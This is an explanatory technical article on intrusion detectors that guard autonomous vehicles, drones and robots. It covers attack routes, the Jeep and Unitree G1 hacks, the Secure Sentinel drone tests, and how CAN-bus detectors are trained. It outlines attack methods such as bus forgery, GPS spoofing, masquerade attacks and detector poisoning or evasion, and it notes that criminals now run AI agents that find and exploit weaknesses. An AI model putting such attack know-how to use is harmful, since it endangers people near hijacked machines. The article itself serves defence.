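# Learning-based intrusion detection as a guard for autonomous machines

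## What an on-board guard does and what it faces

Intrusion detection means monitoring a computer system for signs that someone has broken into it or is trying to. It was first developed for office networks and servers, but engineers now also apply it to autonomous machines, meaning vehicles, drones, robots and other devices that sense their surroundings and act without a person controlling each action. On such a machine, an intrusion is any unauthorised access to its computers, messages or sensor readings, or any manipulation of them. The detector is the software that determines from observations whether to raise an alarm. The guard consists of the detector, the logic that selects a response, and whatever protects them both.

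A detector can apply rules that engineers wrote by hand, or it can learn from recorded data what normal or hostile activity looks like. Learned detectors can detect activity that nobody thought to write a rule for. But their mistakes are hard to predict, and a mistaken reaction by a machine that shares a street with pedestrians can itself cause harm.

### A delivery vehicle and the ways into it

As an invented example, a driverless delivery vehicle works 8 hours a day at up to 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Its guard makes one decision a second, or 28,800 in a working day. The vehicle uses cameras, a laser scanner and a satellite-navigation receiver to work out where it is and what is around it, and wheel-speed and acceleration sensors to measure how it moves. A driving computer turns the readings into a path. Smaller computers called controllers carry out the path, with one each for steering,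 brakes, motor and cargo door.

The controllers exchange messages over a shared wire called a bus. In this vehicle, as in most cars, it is a CAN (controller area network) bus. Every controller on the bus receives every message. A message consists of a number that marks its type and a few bytes of data, such as a requested brake force. In classic CAN, nothing in the message proves who sent it, so an intruder who controls any device with write access to the bus can imitate the others.

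The vehicle also has a cellular modem that connects it to the operator's control centre, Wi-Fi that connects it to the depot, and Bluetooth that lets technicians set it up and customers open the cargo door. New software arrives from the operator's cloud service through an update channel on the cellular link. An intruder could get in through any of these, or through the service socket under a panel. Some attacks do not require access to the vehicle's computers. For example, a transmitter that imitates navigation satellites can shift the position the vehicle calculates without altering its software.

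Attackers can use less obvious routes that lie outside the vehicle. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) names credentials, cloud services and update channels as likely targets. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a researcher who goes by tokay0 found such a flaw in Shark robot vacuums. An attacker with the digital certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region. The researcher tested this on two vacuums bought for the purpose, and the manufacturer fixed the flaw on its cloud side in July 2026.

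The same article gives the first figures from an open database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched the database on 2 December 2026. Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79%) describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network or from nearby, and only 8 require touching the hardware. Of the 255 records about robots specifically, 167 describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The group judged that 81 of the 255 could seriously affect physical safety. These counts of published flaws probably reflect where researchers look at least as much as where attackers succeed.

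### The Jeep, 2015

An attack on a Jeep Cherokee made the danger concrete more than a decade ago. University researchers had shown in 2010 that messages injected into a car's CAN bus could stop the engine and affect the brakes, and in 2011 they did the same remotely, without naming the car. Charlie Miller, then a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive followed with attacks on a Ford and a Toyota. The industry replied that the pair had needed physical access to the cars. Miller and Valasek then set out to attack an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee without physical access.

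In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) got into a car's touch-screen radio through its cellular connection. A separate chip prevented the radio from sending arbitrary messages directly to the car's two CAN buses, but that chip accepted new software without checking where it came from. Once they had replaced its software, they could address every controller on both buses.

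A reporter for *Wired* then drove the car on a highway while the two attacked it from a distance. In the account quoted in Schneier's *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (2015), the reporter narrowly escaped a truck, rolled the Jeep down an exit ramp and got the transmission back by turning the ignition off and on. Later the attackers shut down the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. Among other limits, the attackers could fully control the steering only at low speed, because this depended on diagnostic commands that they could not use when the car was going fast.

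Chrysler had learned of the first flaw in October 2014 and released a patch on 16 July 2015. Eight days later the cellular carrier, Sprint, blocked the route through its network, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, sending the remedy by post on a USB drive. Valasek and Miller estimated that hundreds of thousands of vehicles were vulnerable. Chrysler told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that it had not determined the flaw to be a safety defect. The regulator disagreed in its reply, *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities* (2015).

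In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (2019), Miller counted hundreds of successful attacks on the Jeep and tens of times the pair reprogrammed its controllers. The car never reported any of this to Chrysler or took significant defensive action, and the attacks left almost no forensic trace. If the attackers had been malicious, it is not clear how Chrysler would have found out.

### The Unitree G1, 2026

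The G1 is a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. It weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), costs around $20,000 and is increasingly common in research labs and universities. On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, a write-up on how to take over the EDU version of the G1. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) separates two flaws that other coverage tends to blend. Each gives an attacker full control of the computer that moves the robot. One attack starts from a network connection to the robot and the other starts over Bluetooth, though Laflamme reused part of the first when demonstrating the second.

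The Bluetooth route depended on several weaknesses. The robot accepted the first setup messages from any nearby device, without pairing. The later steps needed a secret key, which the robot gave out only in encrypted form and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. But the service decrypted it for any logged-in account, without checking whether the account's holder owned that robot. The final steps exploited errors in the robot's Wi-Fi setup software. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the public record of the flaw from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, rates its severity 7.7 out of 10 and classes it as missing authentication for a critical function.

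Laflamme, quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), says an intruder with that much control could spy through the cameras and microphones, tamper with perception and movement, or turn off collision detection. The attack can also pass from one G1 to another within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tested this on two robots in one room, so a chain reaction through a warehouse is still a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

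Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, which blocked the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., firmware released on 1 September reportedly blocks the whole chain, but Laflamme has not checked it. This was the second such episode in about a year. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes the first, a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of four Unitree models, including the G1, that researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed in September 2025. That flaw also gave attackers complete control and could spread from robot to robot.

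Open radio links also occur in other firms' products, including ones that are not robots. Element Digital's *Brake Check* (2026) describes a trailer brake controller that let any phone in Bluetooth range apply the brakes at any force, again with no pairing. The maker, Elecbrakes, released a fix seven weeks after the flaw was reported. But owners have to open an app and start the update themselves, and an older model with the same flaw still had no fix when *Brake Check* was published in November.

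### AI-run attacks in autumn 2026

These break-ins took skilled people a long time. Laflamme spent about three months on the G1, and the research for the Jeep paper took three years. The effort needed to break in has provided some protection, but on ordinary computer networks that effort has started to shrink.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers have adopted software written for authorised security testing, in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them, and run it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these tools, Artex. The agents are fast, exhaustive and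 cheap to run at scale. They exploit no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. They are also noisy and so easy to detect for now, though the agency warns that later tools may be stealthier. In December, the NCSC argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for all organisations.

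All of this concerns organisations' networks. Martin's report mentions no attack on a vehicle or a robot, so the rise is not evidence that more machines are being hijacked. The connection to autonomous machines is indirect. The delivery vehicle's operator runs an ordinary network of cloud accounts, an update server and a control centre, and an intruder there may be able to reach every vehicle in the fleet. Unitree's missing ownership check was this type of flaw, an overlooked gap in an online service. The NCSC's examples of what AI can now find in minutes are similar: a forgotten key and an unprotected programming interface.

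### Prevention and detection

Preventive measures come first. Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages, and related techniques reveal any alteration. Access control determines who may do what. With code signing, a controller rejects any software that lacks the maker's digital signature. Miller thinks a signature check on the Jeep's intermediate chip would have made the attack so much harder that the pair would probably have stopped at the radio and never moved the steering wheel. Tesla added such a check after a Chinese research group, Keen Security Lab, broke into a Model S in a similar way.

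Detection is for attacks that prevention has failed to stop. Miller argues for it because no vehicle can be perfectly secure, which is true but does not alone show that a guard is worth its cost. If good practice would stop nearly every attack, as the NCSC says of office networks, an operator might do better to spend the money there.

There are two arguments for putting a guard on a moving machine. The first is that repairs come slowly. In the robot-flaw database, only 127 of the 255 robot records (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, against 90% for AI software. The second is that an intruder can get in without breaking the encryption. In the G1 case, the cloud service gave the key to the wrong person, who could then pass the robot's identity check, so only behaviour could reveal the intrusion. The case does not show that a detector would have noticed in time, and an intruder with full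 control of a computer can also switch off a guard that runs on it.

### Three families of detector

Signature detection raises an alarm when activity matches a known attack pattern. On the delivery vehicle, the detector might store a description of the malformed Bluetooth setup messages from a published attack and compare each incoming message with it. Such a detector seldom mistakes harmless activity for an attack, and each alarm names the attack it matched, but the detector cannot recognize attacks that are not yet on its list.

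Specification-based detection works from a description of what the machine is allowed to do. A rule might forbid opening a diagnostic session on the brake controller while the wheels are turning. Any such session then raises an alarm, even if no one has seen the attack before. The Jeep had a simple, similar check. When its brake controller received contradictory messages, it treated them as a fault and turned collision prevention off, which made forged braking commands much harder to use. In the Toyota Prius that Valasek and Miller had studied earlier, the brake controller obeyed whichever of two contradictory messages arrived more often, so an attacker only had to send more of them. But a rule of this sort covers little beyond the situation its author had in mind. The Jeep's steering had a similar check, and the attackers got around it by first silencing the genuine controller, which left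 no contradiction to detect.

Anomaly detection raises an alarm when activity departs from a model of normal behaviour. Suppose an intruder sends the delivery vehicle a series of short braking commands on an empty, straight road. Each command is well formed and within its permitted range, and the series matches no signature. But in weeks of recorded driving, nearly all braking coincided with an obstacle, a bend or a stop on the route, so a model trained on those recordings would give the series a very low probability. The method's weakness is that unusual behaviour need not be hostile. A street festival or a worn brake pad can also produce driving unlike any in the recordings.

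### What learning adds and what it costs

Engineers can write signatures and specifications by hand, as well as a model of normal behaviour for something as regular as a message that arrives every 20 milliseconds. But a vehicle can have hundreds of message types with many values in each, and the sign of an intrusion may be a relation between several of them that no engineer would have listed. A learning algorithm can extract such relations from recordings. If it learns from normal traffic alone, the result is an anomaly detector. It can also learn from traffic in which someone has labelled the attacks, which is closer to signature detection. The resulting detector may recognise variants of the attacks in its training data but is not guaranteed to recognise an unrelated one.

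The false alarm rate is the share of harmless observations that trigger an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that don't trigger one. Making a given detector more sensitive lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate. The detector on the delivery vehicle makes 28,800 decisions a day, nearly all of them about harmless activity, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm.

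Someone also has to collect training recordings that cover winter, night deliveries and a full load, or the detector will treat the first snowfall as an attack. Normal behaviour changes over time as software is updated or routes change, and this drift makes a trained model out of date. An attacker may corrupt the data from which the detector learns (poisoning), or shape an attack so that a detector already in service does not flag it (evasion). When a learned detector raises an alarm, it often gives little indication why, whereas a rule-based detector shows the technician which rule was broken.

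### Why the guard has to be on board

An office network can send its records to a central team of analysts, who investigate alarms and decide what to do. The delivery vehicle cannot count on that, first because the link to the team may itself be under attack. A jammer can drown out the cellular signal, and an intruder can pose as the control centre. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Spanish researchers found flaws of this sort in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics used by armed forces and security teams. The advisory listed no fix for the flaws. One let an attacker join a live session unnoticed alongside the real operator, and another let an attacker on the local network cut the operator off and keep them from regaining control.

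A driverless vehicle also has no one inside to respond to an attack. For the Jeep, Miller proposed warning the driver and letting the car disable features that are easy to manipulate. In the highway test, the driver resolved the situation by coasting down a ramp and restarting the car.

Time is also a constraint. At full speed, the delivery vehicle travels 10 metres between one decision of its guard and the next. If a remote analyst needs 30 seconds to read an alarm and reply, which would be quick, the vehicle could travel 300 metres in the meantime. The vehicle itself therefore has to make at least the first response, perhaps by entering a safe state (a condition that limits harm, such as a controlled stop).

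The control centre can still compare data from a hundred vehicles and spot an attack that looks like noise on any one of them. It also has far more computing power than the detector on the vehicle, which can use only the processor time and electricity that the driving software leaves over.

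## Choosing what the guard watches and where it runs

An intruder who takes over part of a machine usually disturbs some measurable signals but not others. A forged brake command may have the wrong voltage or arrive at the wrong moment, while a false satellite position can arrive in an otherwise ordinary message. The designer of a guard therefore has to decide what to measure, and then where to put the computer that measures it.

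### Evidence on the bus

*Providing Cyber Situational Awareness on Defense Platform Networks*, an article from about 2017, proposes a Cyber Warning Receiver, a device that monitors the networks inside a military aircraft or vehicle for signs of attack. These networks include CAN and MIL-STD-1553, a data bus common on military aircraft. Neither has a built-in way to prove who sent a message. The article usefully sorts the evidence a guard can watch into layers, from the electrical signal up to the content of messages.

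Each controller drives the wire with slightly different voltages, so a detector that measures the waveform can learn which device normally sends which message. If an intruder plugs a device into the delivery vehicle's service socket and imitates the brake controller, the detector can recognize the forged messages by their waveform, even though their contents are correct. Two devices transmitting at once also distort the signal, which exposes some attempts to drown out a controller. But if the intruder has reprogrammed the brake controller itself, the forged messages come from the correct chip at the correct voltages, so the detector can't distinguish them from real ones.

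The next layer is the address and structure of each message. A detector can keep a list of the message types in use, with the length and format of each, and raise an alarm at anything else. This catches an intruder who probes the bus with unfamiliar messages, but misses a forgery that copies the genuine format exactly. Anyone who has recorded traffic from the same model of vehicle can produce such a forgery.

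Most messages on a vehicle's bus also keep to a schedule. If the wheel-speed message comes every 20 milliseconds, the detector should count 50 a second. An intruder who adds forged copies raises the count, and one who silences the genuine controller leaves a gap. A detector that only counted messages would have caught the attack on the Toyota Prius, in which forged messages had to outnumber genuine ones. Timing does not help when the intruder controls the genuine sender or alters its messages on the way, because the schedule stays intact. It also helps little with messages that have no schedule, such as a command to open the cargo door.

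The last thing to check is the content of messages. A hijacked controller can send false data as part of its normal exchange with the others, so that only the value is wrong. The detector can check whether a value is in range, whether it changes faster than is physically possible, and whether it fits the values around it. This requires knowing which bits of a message hold which quantity, which varies by vendor. A military platform may have dozens of devices and hundreds of message types, so the article proposes learning the relations between values from recorded traffic. Its account of machine learning is out of date, but its layers have held up better. Even a perfect content check would miss false values that are plausible, such as a route that follows real streets to the wrong address.

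A strong attack may disturb several layers, while a subtle one may disturb only one measurement in one layer, so the article proposes that the receiver monitor all the layers and combine the results. *Cyber Warning Receiver* (Hayden, 2018), a US patent application by Patrick Hayden and others, describes a device of the same name that records bus traffic, picks out anomalies, groups those with similar characteristics, and decides whether each group is normal or abnormal. The device keeps a log, and one version also alerts an operator.

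Anomalies are grouped because many have causes other than an attack. On the delivery vehicle, a gap in the brake controller's messages could come from a loose plug. A diagnostic request to that controller, followed by the gap and then by brake messages at an unfamiliar voltage, would look much more like someone silencing the controller and taking its place.

The article says most attacks should be observable on these networks, but it gives no detection or false alarm rates to support this. The claim is more plausible for attacks meant to move or stop a machine than for attacks meant to spy.

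### Evidence from programs and sensors

Some intrusions send no messages on the bus. Someone who has broken into the delivery vehicle's driving computer could copy camera footage and send it out through the cellular modem without giving a command to any controller. The evidence is then in the computer, where an unknown program may start, a familiar one may open a network connection it has never used before, or the processor may be busy at the depot when it should be idle. Horowitz (2015), in *Transitioning System Engineering Research Efforts into Practice*, lists "fingerprints" of a program's processor, memory and power use among the features of one guard. Such measurements reveal little when the programs are behaving properly. If a thief logs in to the control centre with a stolen password and sends the vehicle to a new address, the genuine software carries out the order as usual.

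The bus and the programs also look normal when a transmitter imitates navigation satellites, because the receiver works as designed and reports the false position on time. The attack shows up as a disagreement between that position and the readings from the wheels, the laser scanner or the acceleration sensors. Comparing sensors can expose a fault in any one of them, whatever its cause, but it misses an attack that shifts them all consistently, or one that shifts a single reading so slowly that the error stays within ordinary noise. It also can't detect spying, which doesn't change the readings.

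### Three places for the guard

The simplest guard is an ordinary program on the computer it protects. It needs no new hardware, and it can list running programs and read messages after the computer has decrypted them. But it gets its information from the operating system, and an intruder who controls the operating system can falsify that information or switch the guard off.

A guard can also run on the same device but outside the operating system. One way is to put it in a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system that shares out the hardware. The guard can then inspect memory directly and find a running program that the operating system doesn't list. But it has to identify which bytes of raw memory represent a program or a network connection, and a software update can change how those bytes are laid out.

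The third position is a separate computer with its own connection to the bus. The table compares what the guard can observe on the delivery vehicle from each position.

| Evidence | Program inside the driving computer | Same device, outside the operating system | Separate hardware on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical signal | No | No | Yes, with suitable circuitry |
| Message addresses and structure | Yes, on buses the computer is connected to | If it has access to the bus interface | Yes, on the tapped bus |
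| Timing and sequence | Yes, but less precisely | If it has access to the bus interface | Yes, precisely |
| Message content | Yes, including decrypted content | If it can locate the content in memory | Yes, unless encrypted |
| Program behaviour | In detail, until an intruder controls the operating system | Yes, reconstructed from memory | Only its effects on the bus |
| Agreement between sensors | Yes, for readings the computer receives | If it can locate the readings in memory | Readings on the bus, plus any sensors of its own |

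For the delivery vehicle, a bus tap is probably the better first choice. The driving computer's commands to the brakes and steering have to cross the bus, so an intruder who tries to cause a crash from that computer has to send commands that the tap can record. The tap would miss the stolen camera footage, and it would often detect an intruder only after the first bad command has been sent. A small program on the driving computer could give earlier warning, as long as the guard does not depend on it alone.

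### Choosing what to protect first

A guard on a limited budget cannot monitor everything. Engineers at the University of Virginia and the Georgia Tech Research Institute faced this limit when designing a guard for a drone, with funding from the US Defense Department. *Security Engineering Project* (Horowitz, Beling and colleagues, 2015) describes how one team ranked the drone's functions by importance while another, playing the attacker, judged how difficult each protective measure would make an attack. They scored each measure from 1 to 4 and estimated its cost. They then used a spreadsheet tool to search for the set of measures with the highest total score within the budget, a task known as the knapsack problem.

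Suppose the delivery vehicle's operator has $350 per vehicle to spend and can choose among four checks, with prices and scores invented for this example. A monitor for programs on the driving computer costs $250 and scores 4, an extra position sensor costs $200 and scores 4, a timing check on brake messages costs $100 and scores 3, and a rule for cargo-door commands costs $50 and scores 2. The operator gets the highest total score, 9, by buying everything except the program monitor.

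The tool could also start from the most important function and work down. If the operator ranks the driving computer first and the brakes second, it selects the program monitor and then the timing check, for a total of only 7. Neither answer is clearly correct, because the scores are expert guesses and adding them up counts an attack twice when two checks catch it. People outside the project who tried the tool disagreed about whether an attack on basic operation was worse than one on the mission, since some thought an operator would quickly notice and correct an attack on basic operation.

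Horowitz, who led the project, adds in AFCEA's *Cybersecurity for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Missions* that blocking the easiest attack achieves little if another attack with the same result is nearly as easy.

### The Secure Sentinel in flight

The guard that came out of this work, the Secure Sentinel, flew in October 2014 on a drone with a 16-foot (4.9-metre) wingspan, a commercial autopilot and a steerable camera. It was a separate monitor that looked for behaviour that made no sense given the drone's design and mission, rather than for malicious code. One part of the Sentinel flew on board and another monitored the ground station.

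On a page dated 23 January 2015, the University of Virginia said the team had tested four kinds of attack over five days. The attacks targeted GPS data, waypoints (the points that make up a flight plan), the data attached to transmitted images, and control of the camera. According to the university, the Sentinel rapidly detected and reported each attack and corrected the drone's behaviour. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity concept for unmanned systems* carried nearly the same text.

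The technical report by Horowitz and colleagues gives a more modest account, of two flights, both on 9 October, and three types of attack. In the air, the team reduced the GPS and image-data attacks to one, because it judged that falsifying the position the drone was navigating by was too dangerous. The team connected small computers to the drone's data lines to reproduce the effects of a break-in, rather than actually breaking in, because it reasoned that a good defence should work however the attacker got in. The flights therefore tested whether the Sentinel could recognise the consequences of an intrusion, not whether it could catch one earlier.

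In the waypoint attack, the drone received a new flight plan that its operator had not sent. Software on the ground station logged the operator's keystrokes, and the Sentinel checked this log for a matching entry whenever the flight plan changed. It correctly treated a genuine change as normal. When the attack changed the plan, the Sentinel found no matching entry, raised an alarm and offered to restore the original. The same check would presumably accept a change typed by an intruder at the operator's keyboard.

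One camera attack folded the camera away when its operator tried to track an object, and the other pointed it at the sky. The rules for blocking them came from the mission, since a surveillance camera has no reason to look above the horizon and should fold away only around take-off and landing. Both attacks worked with the defence off, but the Sentinel blocked them on the next pass, when it was on. According to the report, operators need a way to override such rules because an odd command is sometimes legitimate.

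A device that only listens cannot block a command, so the team put one in the line between the camera and the autopilot, where it could stop or change messages. An earlier version, built on a small Linux computer, took 30 seconds to a minute to start, and until then the autopilot and camera could not communicate. Its adapters also delayed each message by several milliseconds. The team replaced it with a simpler chip that started in milliseconds. On the delivery vehicle, an in-line device that failed could cut off the brakes, which is a good reason to begin with a tap that only listens.

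The GPS attack made the position sent to the camera drift from the true one, so the footage carried the wrong coordinates. The Sentinel had two extra GPS receivers, costing about $100 each and made by different manufacturers from the autopilot's. It compared all three and could exclude the one that disagreed. To set a baseline, the team left the receivers in one place for an hour and recorded how far their readings differed. During flight, a statistical test marked a difference as irregular if ordinary noise would produce one that large only 1% of the time. By default, the Sentinel raised an alarm when 25 of the last 30 readings were irregular.

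According to the report, the Sentinel detected the drift "almost immediately" and substituted the correct position. That is too fast for a rule that needs at least 25 seconds of evidence. But the in-line device also had a simpler rule, which raised an alarm when the position was more than 100 metres off. The planned attack shifted the reported position by 100 metres every second, so the simpler rule would have caught it within about two seconds and may well have been the one that worked. The attack was also fairly obvious, since the false position drifted away nearly three times as fast as the drone cruised. A tolerance of 100 metres may be enough for aerial footage, but an error that large could put the delivery vehicle on the wrong street.

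The voting often produced many false alarms in poor weather. A transmitter that imitated GPS satellites could also have fooled all three receivers at once, because they all relied on those satellites. The team had designed the check to catch a flaw planted in one manufacturer's chips, and recommended adding motion sensors that do not depend on GPS.

### An alarm nobody had planned

In one attack, the team tried to change the drone's flight plan while showing the operator a false picture of the drone still on course, but the main display froze instead. The operator switched to a backup control station and sent commands to return the drone to its pattern. The Sentinel had no information about the backup station, so it reported the operator's commands as a cyberattack.

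Horowitz and colleagues reasonably call this a defining moment for the tests, because an intruder with a rogue control station would look the same. But the commands were legitimate, so this was also a false alarm, raised while the operator was trying to recover from a failure. If the Sentinel had restored the previous flight plan automatically, it could have undone the recovery. The false alarm did no harm because a person had to approve the correction. The delivery vehicle's guard would need an up-to-date list of everyone allowed to give commands, including technicians and backup centres that might take over only once a year.

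### How pilots reacted

The Sentinel sent its alarms to a separate security officer rather than to the drone's pilot, because the team did not want to add to the pilot's workload and because the pilot could be the attacker. At the time of the report, only the developers had used the officer's display.

The university and the research organisation MITRE tested similar alerts with military drone pilots in tabletop simulations at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The system reported an attack and suggested a remedy, such as resetting a waypoint or switching from GPS to a less accurate but more trusted form of navigation. According to AFCEA, the pilots found the detection useful but did not always trust the remedy. One would have ended the mission anyway, fearing that more of the attack was still to come. Another wanted a security expert to consult in real time, and a third worried that an attacker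 might have taken over the monitor to provoke a bad decision.

These doubts are reasonable, and more accurate detection would settle only some of them. A pilot can learn from an alarm that one thing is wrong, but not that everything else is sound. It is hard to say how common such reactions were, because the technical report's volume on human factors is available only to the government on request, and AFCEA does not give the number of pilots or say how they responded to false alerts.

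### A baseline made by hand

The public account of the flights also has gaps. The report describes most attacks as one pass with the defence off and another with it on, and gives no miss rate or number of false alarms per flight hour. A detector that missed half of these attacks would have an even chance of passing a single trial. A single trial is therefore weaker evidence for the GPS comparison, whose result depends on noise, than for the camera rules, which should block the same command every time. The same team also designed both the attacks and the defences. Accounts differ on basic facts too. AFCEA dates the flights to December 2014 and says the Sentinel used circuit boards from three manufacturers, while the technical report dates them to October and says that only one type of board, the Raspberry Pi, flew.

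Still, the Sentinel shows that a guard can do a lot with almost no learning. Engineers who knew the drone well wrote the Sentinel's checks by hand, mostly in programs of under 500 lines, and only the GPS comparison took its settings from recorded data. The group later started projects on police cars and on a self-driving vehicle from Perrone Robotics.

Equivalent rules for the delivery vehicle might forbid opening the cargo door away from a scheduled stop, or require a matching record at the control centre for every change of route. A learned detector costs more to build and its decisions are harder to explain, so it is worth using only if it catches intrusions that these rules miss. The short braking commands on an empty road are one example, since a rule like the Sentinel's would flag them only if an engineer had anticipated that situation.

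## Training a detector on a machine's message traffic

To build a learned detector for the delivery vehicle, engineers record the traffic on its bus during ordinary working days. If they want the detector to recognise particular attacks, they also stage those attacks on a test vehicle and record the traffic. A training program then adjusts a model until it can distinguish normal traffic from attacks or, if the data contain no attacks, until it can reproduce normal traffic accurately. What the detector can notice depends largely on which numbers the engineers extract from each message and whether they train it on attacks.

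### Turning messages into numbers

A model needs its input as numbers in a fixed arrangement, so *CANMentor* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) converts each CAN message into 76 values. The first 11 are the bits of the identifier, which marks the message's type. The next 64 are the bits of the payload, the data the message carries, with zeros added if the message is short. The last is the time since the previous message on the bus. The researchers rescale this gap by subtracting the average gap in the training recordings and dividing by the standard deviation, so a value near zero means the gap is close to the average.

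A single message seldom reveals much, so most detectors examine a window of consecutive messages. A sliding window moves forward one message at a time, giving the model each message's recent history. With a window of 100 messages, the input would be a grid of 100 rows and 76 columns.

Nothing in the raw bits marks where one quantity ends and the next begins. *Phantom of the Masquerade* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a database file that translates payloads into time series of signals such as speed. But manufacturers keep these files confidential, according to *A survey of learning-based intrusion detection systems for in-vehicle networks* (Althunayyan, Javed and Rana, 2026). The operator of a delivery fleet might get the file from the vehicle's manufacturer, while outside researchers often have to work with the raw bits.

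Engineers can also leave out some of the values to save computing time. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (2026) separates detectors that use only the flow of traffic, such as identifiers and timing, from detectors that inspect the payload. Flow-based detectors need less computation, but they can't detect a change that appears only in the payload.

### Two attacks on the wheel-speed message

Suppose the delivery vehicle's wheel-speed message is due every 10 milliseconds, and the gaps between messages have a standard deviation of 0.2 milliseconds because a message has to wait while one with higher priority is on the bus. An intruder plugs a device into the service socket and sends forged wheel-speed messages, also every 10 milliseconds, while the genuine controller keeps transmitting. The average gap halves to 5 milliseconds. If each forged message arrives 3 milliseconds after a genuine one, the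 gaps alternate between 3 and 7 milliseconds. These are 35 and 15 standard deviations below normal, so the first forged message is enough to reveal the attack.

This works if the detector measures the gap between messages of the same type, but Liu and colleagues measure the gap from the previous message of any type. On a bus with 2,000 messages a second, the forged stream would shorten that average gap only from 0.50 to 0.48 milliseconds. The window still contains evidence of the forgery, because wheel-speed identifiers appear twice as often as usual, but the model has to learn to count them.

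Suppose the intruder has reprogrammed the wheel-speed controller itself. It still sends one message every 10 milliseconds, but it reports 6 metres per second when the vehicle is moving at 10, and the driving computer may respond by accelerating. The number of messages and the gaps between them remain normal. Researchers call an attack a masquerade if it replaces the genuine messages and keeps to their schedule, and *Phantom of the Masquerade* describes such attacks as particularly hard to detect. Only a detector that reads the payload could notice this one.

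### Learning from labelled attacks

In *Deep Defence on Wheels*, Khandelwal and Shreejith (2026) built the two main types of learned detector and put both on one chip. One is a supervised classifier, a model trained on examples labelled with the right answer.

The classifier receives each message as 20 small numbers that represent its identifier and payload. A type of neural network called an LSTM (long short-term memory) processes the first ten numbers, then the other ten, carrying a summary from the first half to the second. Further layers turn the final summary into a probability for each of five classes: normal traffic, flooding, messages with random content (fuzzing), forged engine-speed messages and forged gear messages. The whole network has about 6,200 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

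For each training message, the program calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole data set many times. Khandelwal and Shreejith trained on 10 million messages from the public Car Hacking data set. They kept the version with the lowest loss on a separate set of 1.24 million messages, to avoid choosing a network that had merely memorised its training examples. In use, the detector raises an alarm when the most probable class is an attack.

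On 620,200 test messages from the same data set, the classifier made 11 mistakes: seven false alarms among about 502,600 harmless messages, and four missed fuzzing messages. Even at this low rate, a bus with 2,000 messages a second would have a false alarm about every 36 seconds. Khandelwal and Shreejith also trained versions for three cars in a second data set. The version for a Hyundai Sonata made 7 mistakes in 75,000 messages, and the one for a Chevrolet Spark made 149 in 50,000, mostly missed fuzzing messages. They suspect that the Spark recordings contained too few fuzzing messages.

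The attacks in these recordings were crude. In Car Hacking, for example, the forged gear messages came every millisecond. The classifier examines each message alone, without timing information, so it must have recognised the forgeries by their bits. If an intruder later sent an exact copy of a genuine message, the classifier would have to give the copy the same label as the original. Althunayyan and colleagues describe a 2023 detector with this limitation. Its designers added a second model that examines sequences of identifiers to catch such replays.

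A classifier also has no general way to recognise an attack that was missing from its training data. Its probabilities must add up to 1 across the classes it was trained on, so it will assign a new attack to one of them, possibly to normal traffic. An operator can't rely on a low top probability as a warning. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can give a high probability to the wrong class when an attack was rare in its training data.

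The training data must also be labeled. Someone has to stage each attack on the delivery vehicle and mark which messages were hostile, work that Althunayyan and colleagues describe as slow and prone to error.

### Learning from normal traffic alone

The other detector on Khandelwal and Shreejith's chip is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The compressed form is too small to preserve every possible input. A network trained only on normal traffic therefore learns to rely on the regularities of that traffic, and it tends to rebuild unfamiliar traffic badly. The detector's score is the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the input and the rebuilt version.

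This autoencoder reads blocks of 100 consecutive 12-bit identifiers, or 1,200 bits, and scores each block by the number of bits it rebuilds wrongly. Khandelwal and Shreejith split their attack-free recordings into three parts, one to train the network, one to choose the best version and one to set the threshold. They raised the threshold until none of 150 normal blocks triggered an alarm, reaching 68 wrong bits for the Sonata and 49 for the Spark. They then rounded the network's parameters to 8 bits each to fit the chip. This changed the errors slightly, so they repeated the procedure and got thresholds of 73 and 52.

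The pair used no attacks until the final test, in which they report accuracy above 99%. The attacks were flooding, fuzzing and a "malfunction" attack that targets particular identifiers, all well known to researchers but absent from the model's training data. The check on false alarms was weaker. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of normal blocks would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none in a test of 150.

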